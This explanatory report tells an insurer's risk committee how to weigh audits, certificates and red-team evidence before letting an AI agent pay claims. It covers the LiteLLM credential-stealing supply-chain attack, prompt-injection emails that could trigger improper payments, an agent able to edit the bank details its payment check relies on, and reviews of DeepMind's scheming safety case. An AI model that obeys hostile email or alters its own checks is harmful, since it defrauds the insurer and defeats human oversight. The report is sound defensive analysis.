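HITRUST reports that 99.62% of its certified environments had no reported breach in 2025. It contrasts this with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of organisations said they had experienced one. Taken at face value, these figures put the breach rate in certified environments at less than a hundredth of the rate in the surveys.

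HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one product of a large company, while the surveys it cites cover the whole company. The British survey also counts any "breach or attack", including attacks that failed.

Liu's data, which may offer a fairer comparison, show that about 1.2% of American listed companies had a publicly recorded breach in a given year. This would make HITRUST's environments about three times safer, but the comparison is rough because Liu's data end in 2016 and cover whole companies.

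HITRUST also says that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach over four years. This is almost exactly the average of its four yearly rates, so it is probably an annual rate. If so, an environment that stayed certified for all four years would have had about a 2% chance of a reported breach.

The yearly breach rate fell from 0.59% in 2024 to 0.38% in 2025, which HITRUST presents as a sign of improvement. With 1,000 environments, for example, this would be a fall from about six breaches to four, which could easily be due to chance.

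HITRUST makes a serious effort to find breaches. Certified companies must report them under their contracts, outside assessors ask about them a year after the most demanding certification, and HITRUST monitors public sources. Its figures are reasonable evidence that breaches inside certified environments are rare, but they don't show how much of this is due to certification.

### Selection and reporting

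Careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates. If so, certified companies would have fewer breaches even if the audits changed nothing.

This is a serious problem for a supplier deciding whether an audit is worth paying for. It matters less to the insurer, which only wants to know which supplier is safer and can use the certificate as a sign of care. A SOC 2 report is a weaker sign because large customers often demand one from every supplier.

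Selection could also make audits look useless in a simple comparison of audited and unaudited companies, even if the audits help. Schoenfeld's finding suggests that companies with SOC audits tend to be the ones that handle other people's data, which makes them more attractive to attackers.

Reporting causes a separate problem:

reported rate = true rate × share of breaches that someone detects and reports

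Suppose 4% of certified companies and 6% of uncertified ones have a breach each year. If the certified companies detect and report three-quarters of their breaches and the others only a third, the reported rates are 3% and 2%. The certified companies look worse even though they have fewer breaches, so an insurer can't use the reported rates to tell which supplier is safer.

### No separate results for AI

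None of the studies cited here looks at AI systems separately. HITRUST says its AI security certificate covers over 97% of the attack techniques observed against AI, according to TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*. Like other coverage figures, this one doesn't measure how often certified AI systems fail.

To settle the question, researchers would need:

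- a list of AI systems in use, with and without certificates, including those whose suppliers failed or abandoned an audit;
- the scope and dates of each certificate;
- every serious incident under a single definition, with its cause, whether or not it fell within the certificate's scope;
- the amount of work each system did, such as the number of emails it read or payments it made.

Researchers would also need a way to deal with selection. If a group of large customers drew lots to decide which half of their suppliers needed certificates this year and which half next year, researchers could compare the two halves before the second half had to be certified. If 2% of uncertified suppliers had a serious incident in a year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 suppliers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

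Some of the data needed to compare audited and unaudited organisations exists. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 1,969 distinct breaches in 5,429 American notices from the first half of the year. But breach notices mostly concern personal data, so a case of an AI agent paying a fraudster might never appear in them. Insurers' claims records would be a better source, because the victim has a reason to report the loss.

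### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface and track the cost. Software like this often runs alongside the keys for many AI services, which makes it a good target for thieves.

On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. According to TechInformed, both versions were designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and send them to an outside address. They stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. At the end of March, people and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM nearly 3.5 million times a day. That rate amounts to about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many might be of other versions.

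The attack began with another company's product. LiteLLM used Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws, in the automated process that builds its releases. On 19 March, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. LiteLLM traced its own breach to the compromised scanner and named three weaknesses that made the damage worse. All three fall within areas that SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover:

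| Weakness | Area of control | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy it used | Suppliers and changes | Whether the company reviews its vendors, though a free tool may not be on the list |
| Long-lived credentials for publishing releases sat in the build system's settings | Access | Who could use them, and whether the company followed its own rules for storing them |
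| Build tasks shared one environment | Access and operations | Whether tasks were kept apart, if the company had listed this as a control |

At the time of the breach, LiteLLM said on its website that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the company had obtained both through Delve, which denies accusations of faking compliance work. These facts don't show that better reports would have prevented the breach.

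Even impeccable reports might not have prevented the attack, because the SOC 2 criteria let a company choose its own controls. If LiteLLM had listed a control requiring a fixed version of every outside tool, a good accountant might have noticed that Trivy was an exception, and LiteLLM might have corrected it. Without such a control, an honest and competent accountant could have issued a clean report, and the attack could have happened in the same way. The accountant might even have counted Trivy in LiteLLM's favour, since scanning for flaws is a standard control.

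A yearly audit would also almost certainly have missed the compromise, because only five days passed between the attack on Trivy and the malicious LiteLLM releases. The breach is therefore poor evidence about whether the accusations against Delve are true.

The attack on LiteLLM might not have counted as a breach of a certified system. LiteLLM said the attack didn't affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. If a scheme had certified only the hosted service and counted breaches as HITRUST does, its breach-free rate would have stayed at 100%.

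LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces a new report. A customer should check whether the report covers the process that builds and publishes releases.

### One breach and one quiet year

Suppose 1% of well-run suppliers and 3% of badly run ones have a breach each year. About ten of every 1,000 well-run suppliers would still have a breach, so a single breach doesn't show that a supplier's certificate was worthless.

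A quiet year is even less informative, because 97% of the badly run suppliers will have one too. If the committee initially thinks a supplier is equally likely to be well or badly run, a breach should lower its estimate of the chance that the supplier is well run from 50% to 25%. A quiet year should raise it to only 50.5%, and ten quiet years in a row to about 55%.

Some years with no reported incidents also include attacks that nobody noticed. A researcher discovered the malicious LiteLLM release because a bug in it crashed computers. Without that bug, the release might have gone on stealing passwords for much longer.

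The cause of a breach can reveal more than the breach itself. If investigators found that a control the accountant had reported as working never existed, that would disprove that part of the report. But companies seldom publish enough for customers to learn the cause. *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), by ITRC, a non-profit that tracks identity theft, reports that only 24% of American breach notices in the first half of 2026 gave details of how the attack happened. LiteLLM disclosed more than most companies, and the insurer can ask its own supplier about the same three weaknesses.

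## How a risk committee can weigh the evidence

No study yet compares breaches at AI suppliers with and without certificates, so the insurer's committee has to judge the strength of the evidence in its file from what each examiner did. One workable method has five steps: write specific claims, argue for them, grade the documents, ask how often an insecure system would come with the same documents, and decide.

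### Step one: write claims that could turn out false

In place of "is it secure?", the committee should list the losses it fears most and write a claim about each:

- In the first year, at most one in a thousand hostile emails from outsiders causes the agent, in the version and with the permissions the insurer will use, to issue an improper payment.
- No email can make the agent send one claimant's records to somebody else.
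- Nobody at the supplier can raise the agent's payment limit alone.

The first is a testable version of "an email cannot cause an unauthorised payment", and it matters most to the insurer. Each of the others needs its own evidence.

Vague claims waste a reviewer's time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A risk committee faces the same problem when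 a supplier promises security "in normal use" without defining normal use.

### Step two: build a short assurance case

An assurance case sets out the claim, argument and evidence in writing, together with the doubts that remain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call these doubts *defeaters*, meaning reasons the argument might fail. Suppose the supplier says that software outside the model compares every payment with the insurer's records. The case for the payment claim then fits on half a page:

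- *Claim:* at most one hostile email in a thousand causes an improper payment.
- *Argument:* an improper payment requires two failures. The model has to obey the email, and the payment software has to let the payment through.
- *Evidence about the model:* the red-team summary.
- *Evidence about the payment software:* none in the file.
- *Condition:* every payment goes through that software.

Writing this down shows that there is no evidence for the safeguard the insurer would most like to rely on, a gap that four impressive documents had obscured.

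The argument also depends on its condition. If the agent also has a refund tool that bypasses the payment software, the argument fails even if the software works perfectly. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend stating such conditions explicitly, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide" and the conclusion follows from the premises.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining one casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting one casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim.

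| Doubt | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes an email that triggers a payment every time | Rebutting | A fix, followed by a new test with new attacks |
| Whoever scored the 300 attempts read only the agent's replies and could have missed a silent payment | Undermining | The payment logs from the test |
| The testers attacked the June version, and the insurer will use a later one | Undercutting | A test of the later version |
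| The agent can edit the bank details that the payment software checks | Undercutting | Settings that show it has no such permission |

The last doubt is the most serious because, if the agent can edit those details, one email could defeat both safeguards by getting the agent to change the details and then requesting a payment that matches them.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each doubt's rationale, assumptions, severity and likelihood. The rationale matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer will want to know why. The committee can leave small doubts open, but it should count them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that ten minor concerns might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

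The confidence an argument can support depends partly on how its parts fit together. In the insurer's case, either safeguard alone can stop a payment. If the committee is 60% sure of the model and 90% sure of the software, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%.

A promise to switch off a misbehaving agent is weaker because every step has to succeed. Barrett and colleagues consider a plan in which a developer detects a new kind of cyberattack, revises its safety case and takes its AI system offline, all within a week. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step, as Bloomfield and Rushby report them, were 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives the whole plan about a 22% chance of working. For part of an argument with seven components, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence overall.

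The supplier can write the first draft of the case, but someone at the insurer should try to refute it. People who argue for their own system tend to find the evidence they are looking for. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and this led them to a weak premise, that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm. Their counterexample was Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty code in 2012. Without any stealth, the code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

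### Step three: grade each document against one claim

The same document can be strong evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another, so the committee has to grade it separately for each. For the payment claim, the insurer's file might look like this:

| Document | Relevance | Scope | Depth | Independence | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS map | Low | Unclear | None, since nobody tested anything | None | September 2025 release |
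| SOC 2 report | Low | Leaves out the model; payment tool unclear | Good for the listed controls | Fair | Depends on when the test period ended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Low | Unclear without the statement of applicability | A few days of records and interviews | Fair, if the certifier is accredited | Up to three years, with yearly visits |
| Red-team summary | High | June version of the agent | Unknown | Unknown, probably poor | Older than three changes to the agent |

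The committee shouldn't average these grades. Relevance and scope come first, because an examination of the wrong system is of no use, however thorough, independent and recent it is.

The age of evidence matters mainly because systems change. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers whose method for judging test results was extensively validated on the previous version of a system. That validation doesn't show how well the method handles requirements that have changed since, so the engineers should give it no weight unless they know more about what changed. The June red-team test has the same problem if one of the later changes affected how the agent reads email.

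It helps to split a test's relevance into smaller questions. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument asked whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Similarly, the insurer's summary may be decent evidence that the June agent resisted those 300 emails, but it is weak evidence that next year's agent will resist fraudsters.

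The SOC 2 report and the certificate still have some use despite their low grades. The same reviewers argue that product tests are never enough on their own for a high-stakes decision, and that aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about the organisation behind the product. The SOC 2 accountant's tests of how staff review changes can help the insurer judge whether the agent that passes a test in January will still be the one in use in June.

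### Step four: ask how often a bad system would have the same document

A supplier with a gullible agent can also own a clean SOC 2 report. To judge what the report adds, the committee has to estimate how often that happens. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a document is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the document if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

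Bloomfield and Rushby trace this way of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They think people usually find it easier to estimate how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than to estimate directly how probable the claim is, given the evidence.

Suppose the committee is 60% confident in the payment claim before it sees a supplier's SOC 2 report. It thinks 95% of suppliers whose agents meet the claim would have a clean report, and so would 70% of those whose agents don't. Among 1,000 suppliers, 600 would have agents that meet the claim, and 570 of those would have a clean report. Of the other 400, 280 would also have one. So 570 of the 850 suppliers with clean reports have agents that meet the claim, and a clean report raises the committee's confidence from 60% to about 67%.

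Now suppose skilled testers run an adaptive test and fail to fool the agent. The committee thinks this would happen with 60% of the good agents and 10% of the bad ones. The first figure is only 60% because the claim allows one success in a thousand, so even a good agent can fail a demanding test.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 60% |
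|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SOC 2 report | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 67% |
| Clean adaptive test | 60% | 10% | 6 | 90% |
| Both, if independent | 57% | 7% | 8.1 | 92% |

Once the committee has the test, the SOC 2 report adds only two percentage points.

All of these inputs, including the starting 60%, are judgements. If the committee started at 30%, the same two documents would bring it to 78%. If the committee thought that 30% of bad agents would pass the adaptive test, because the testers were only moderately good, that test alone would raise its belief from 60% to 75%.

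The committee can check its inputs by imagining the opposite result. If 95% of good suppliers and 70% of bad ones get a clean report, then 5% and 30% don't, and a report that wasn't clean should lower the committee's belief that the supplier is good from 60% to 20%. That seems far too much for an examination in which nobody sent the agent a hostile email. If the committee agrees, its 70% was too low. If 90% of bad suppliers get a clean report, one that isn't clean lowers the belief to 43%, and a clean one raises it only to 61%. The earlier figure of 67% therefore gives the SOC 2 report too much weight.

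The insurer has only the supplier's two-page summary, not an adaptive test, and the supplier might have run several tests and sent the best one. Perhaps 80% of suppliers with good agents could produce such a summary, and 60% of those with bad agents. The summary would then raise the probability that the agent is good from 60% to 67%, no more than the SOC 2 report does on the generous figures.

The supplier can't choose these numbers for the committee. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) stresses that, in Good's account, the person who receives the evidence forms their own view of its weight. A supplier that writes "this test gives 99% confidence" has given its own opinion, and the committee still has to form its own.

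Better scoring can raise the likelihood ratio without more attacks. In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging the results is unreliable. Requiring the developers to show first that the specification is testable improves the judging and lowers that figure to 13%. Correct software passes about 99% of the time in both cases, so the ratio rises from 3 to about 7.5. Similarly, the insurer might learn more if testers checked the payment logs than if they sent another 300 emails.

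### Counting the same evidence once

The committee can multiply likelihood ratios only if the documents are independent. That is, if the committee already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one document would not help it predict whether the other was clean.

Suppose the supplier's adaptive test comes back clean, which raises the committee's belief to 90%. The supplier then gets a security rating from another firm, whose analysts read only the test report and agree with it. Given that report, they would probably have issued the same rating whether the agent was good or bad. The rating therefore has a ratio of about 1, and belief should stay at 90%. If the committee also gave the rating a ratio of 6, its belief would mistakenly rise to 98%.

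A formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby makes the same point. For a claim *C* and two pieces of evidence:

P(*C* | both) ÷ P(*C* | first) = P(second | *C* and first) ÷ P(second | first)

The second piece of evidence adds most when the committee would expect it if the claim were true but would find it surprising given the first piece alone. A rating that merely repeats the test is unsurprising in either case, so the two probabilities on the right are nearly equal and the committee's belief hardly changes.

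Most overlaps are partial, and their extent can matter a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which two lines of support each justify 49% confidence. Together they could justify anything from 49%, if they deal with exactly the same doubts, to 98%, if they deal with entirely different ones.

The four documents in the insurer's file probably overlap a lot, since they may all rely on the supplier's own list of systems. Suppose the committee gives the ATLAS map a ratio of 1, the SOC 2 report 1.36, the certificate 1.13 and the red-team summary 1.33. Treating them as independent would raise belief from 60% to 75%. If the weaker documents added nothing to the SOC 2 report, belief would rise only to 67%. The committee can reasonably put its belief between 67% and 75%, though even that range relies on the generous figure for SOC 2.

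Opinions can also depend on one another. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument recommend that people assess such matters alone before discussing them, to avoid groupthink. Committee members could write down their probabilities before the meeting. Barrett and colleagues tried a cheaper panel, made up of 50 copies of one language model in the roles of different experts. Ten runs of the panel usually gave answers within a few percentage points of each other. But the copies have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

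### Step five: change what a mistake would cost

The committee could ask for another certificate or reduce the damage a bad agent can do. A rough calculation helps it compare these options.

Suppose the agent can pay up to £5,000 at a time. With 500 hostile emails a year, fraudsters would get at most £2,500 a year on average if the claim is true. If it is false and one email in 20 works, they would get £125,000. With 67% belief in the claim, the expected loss is:

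0.67 × £2,500 + 0.33 × £125,000 ≈ £42,900 a year

- *Another certificate.* If it raises belief to 70%, the expected loss falls to about £39,300.
- *A limit of £500, with a person approving anything larger.* If fraudsters ask for £500 each time, the expected loss falls to about £4,300. If they ask for £5,000 and the reviewer misses one fraud in five, it falls to about £8,600.

Honest people also claim more than £500, and the limit sends their claims to a reviewer. If there are 4,000 such claims a year and each takes ten minutes to review, at £30 an hour, the reviews cost £20,000. After that cost, the limit still leaves the insurer about £14,000 a year better off, even with the careless reviewer. The certificate saves less than £4,000, before subtracting its price.

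The £500 limit also reduces the loss on an unusually bad day, which an average does not show. But a fraudster with an email that always works might send it 100 times in an afternoon and still collect £50,000. Knight Capital's loss shows how fast software can repeat a mistake. The insurer therefore also needs to cap the total that the agent can pay in a day, at a little more than honest claims require on a busy day.

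Human approval is less reliable than it sounds. A review of DeepMind's argument lists the usual problems: people trust automated suggestions too readily, stop noticing frequent alerts, work under time pressure, and can be misled by what the model writes. The person who approves a payment should see the original email and the insurer's records as well as the agent's summary. The software should reject the payment if nobody answers the approval request.

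### Are the numbers worth having?

Many safety specialists would object to this arithmetic. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. The inventors had mostly illustrated their techniques with an example rather than testing them, and Graydon and Holloway found cases where the techniques gave implausible results. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such methods and one had a positive view.

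Even careful advocates of numerical estimates can produce misleading figures. Bloomfield and Rushby report the product of those three rough estimates for the shutdown plan as 21.772%. In another of their examples, tests give 95% confidence in a claim and a second method gives 90%. Adjusting for doubt about whether the two are independent brings the combined figure to 89.5%, so adding favourable evidence has apparently made the claim less likely than it was with the tests alone. Precise figures can also lead people to overlook good judgement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

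But words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, and that this misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. If the minutes describe the risk as "moderate", one member may mean 5% and another 40% without either realizing that they disagree.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument considered whether the evidence was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They gave their ratings in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because their estimates were subjective and the evidence overlapped. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look closely, though its outputs were not directly useful. A committee that dislikes percentages could use the same method.

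The better reason to use the numbers is that a decision rarely needs them to be precise. On the figures above, the £500 limit pays for itself whenever the committee's confidence in the claim is below about 82%. The committee doesn't have to settle whether its confidence is 67% or 75%, because both lead to the same choice.

Trying other inputs also shows which guess matters most. If a bad agent obeyed one email in 100 instead of one in 20, the limit would save only about £8,000 a year, less than the £20,000 it costs in staff time. The committee should therefore focus less on the SOC 2 report and more on how badly a bad agent would fail. It might still keep the limit and accept the net cost of £12,000 a year to avoid a disaster in a single afternoon.

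### The decision on the insurer's agent

The committee has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept | Belief is high enough for the money at risk, and no open doubt is likely to change it |
| Restrict the agent's authority | The doubt is about the agent, and something outside the model can cap the loss |
| Demand named evidence | A particular document or test could change the decision |
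| Refuse | Nobody can cap the loss, or the supplier won't explain how payments work |

Slides from NCC Group (2024) describe the purpose of an assurance case as supporting a decision to deploy a system or not, with the evaluators' judgement in a short summary. The insurer's summary could read as follows:

> The committee has seen little evidence that the agent resists hostile email. For six months, the agent may pay claims of up to £500 each, within a daily total. It may pay only to bank details that it cannot change. A person approves everything else. The committee will consider a limit of £5,000 when it has the evidence listed below.

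This approach restricts the agent and requires evidence. It also depends on the insurer confirming, before launch, that the agent can't change the limit, the bank details or the payment software. If the supplier can't demonstrate that, the committee should refuse to let the agent issue payments. The agent could still sort emails and draft decisions for staff.

The list of evidence should be short, and each item should be able to change the decision:

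1. An adaptive test of the version in use, by a firm that the insurer chooses, with every attempt reported.
2. A test in which someone submits improper payments directly to the payment software.
3. The SOC 2 accountant's results for changes to permissions, with confirmation that the payment tool was inside the boundary.

The list omits another certificate because it would leave belief well below 82%. A clean adaptive test could raise belief to about 90%, but the test would need about 3,000 clean attempts to support a rate of one in a thousand. The second item therefore matters at least as much as the first.

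Some questions are worth asking in a meeting, where the supplier has less time to polish the answer:

- What is the weakest part of your case? The committee should form its own view first, as DeepMind's reviewers recommend.
- What can the agent not do, whatever the model decides? The Cloud Security Alliance treats a model's refusals and output filters as a first line of defence for agents. The insurer needs to hear about the last line.
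- Who confirmed that you fixed the problems from the previous audit? The Alliance wants independent auditors to verify this.
- Since each report, have you changed your infrastructure, your security team or your own suppliers? Mondaq suggests this question for anyone who relies on a SOC 2 report.
- Which test result would have made you delay the launch?
- If the agent starts paying fraudsters at six on a Friday evening, who switches it off, and when did they last practise?

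Mondaq advises matching the effort to the supplier's risk, so a tool that only drafts letters wouldn't need all of this. It also warns fiduciaries of American employee benefit plans that merely collecting a SOC 2 report may not satisfy their duty of prudence. That duty is specific to those plans, but the reasoning applies to any board. A committee can show that it read the file by writing down its claims, doubts and reasons.

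### When to reopen the decision

For the insurer, these events should trigger the kind of review that Brundage and colleagues recommend:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change | Rerun old attacks at once; commission a new test if the change is material |
| Someone exempts a sender or payee from a check | Treat it as a change to the agent |
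| A hostile email planted by the insurer leads to an attempted payment | Send all payments to a person until someone finds the cause |
| A researcher publishes an attack on the same model | Try it on the agent within days |
| The supplier or the model's developer reports a breach | Ask whether the payment key or the model was exposed; replace the key if in doubt |
| A document expires, or its examiner faces credible accusations | Set that document's likelihood ratio to 1 and recalculate |
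| Six months pass without any of these | Review the decision anyway |

Recalculating takes a minute and shows which document the decision depends on. Suppose a clean adaptive test has raised the insurer's belief to 92%, and the insurer has raised the limit to £5,000. If it then learns that the SOC 2 accountant copied the test results from another client's report, the SOC 2 report no longer counts as evidence and belief falls to 90%. The committee should ask hard questions about the supplier, but the limit can stay at £5,000 for now. If the supplier instead replaces the model, every certificate in the file is still valid, but the adaptive test no longer applies. Belief falls to 67%, and the limit should go back to £500 that day.
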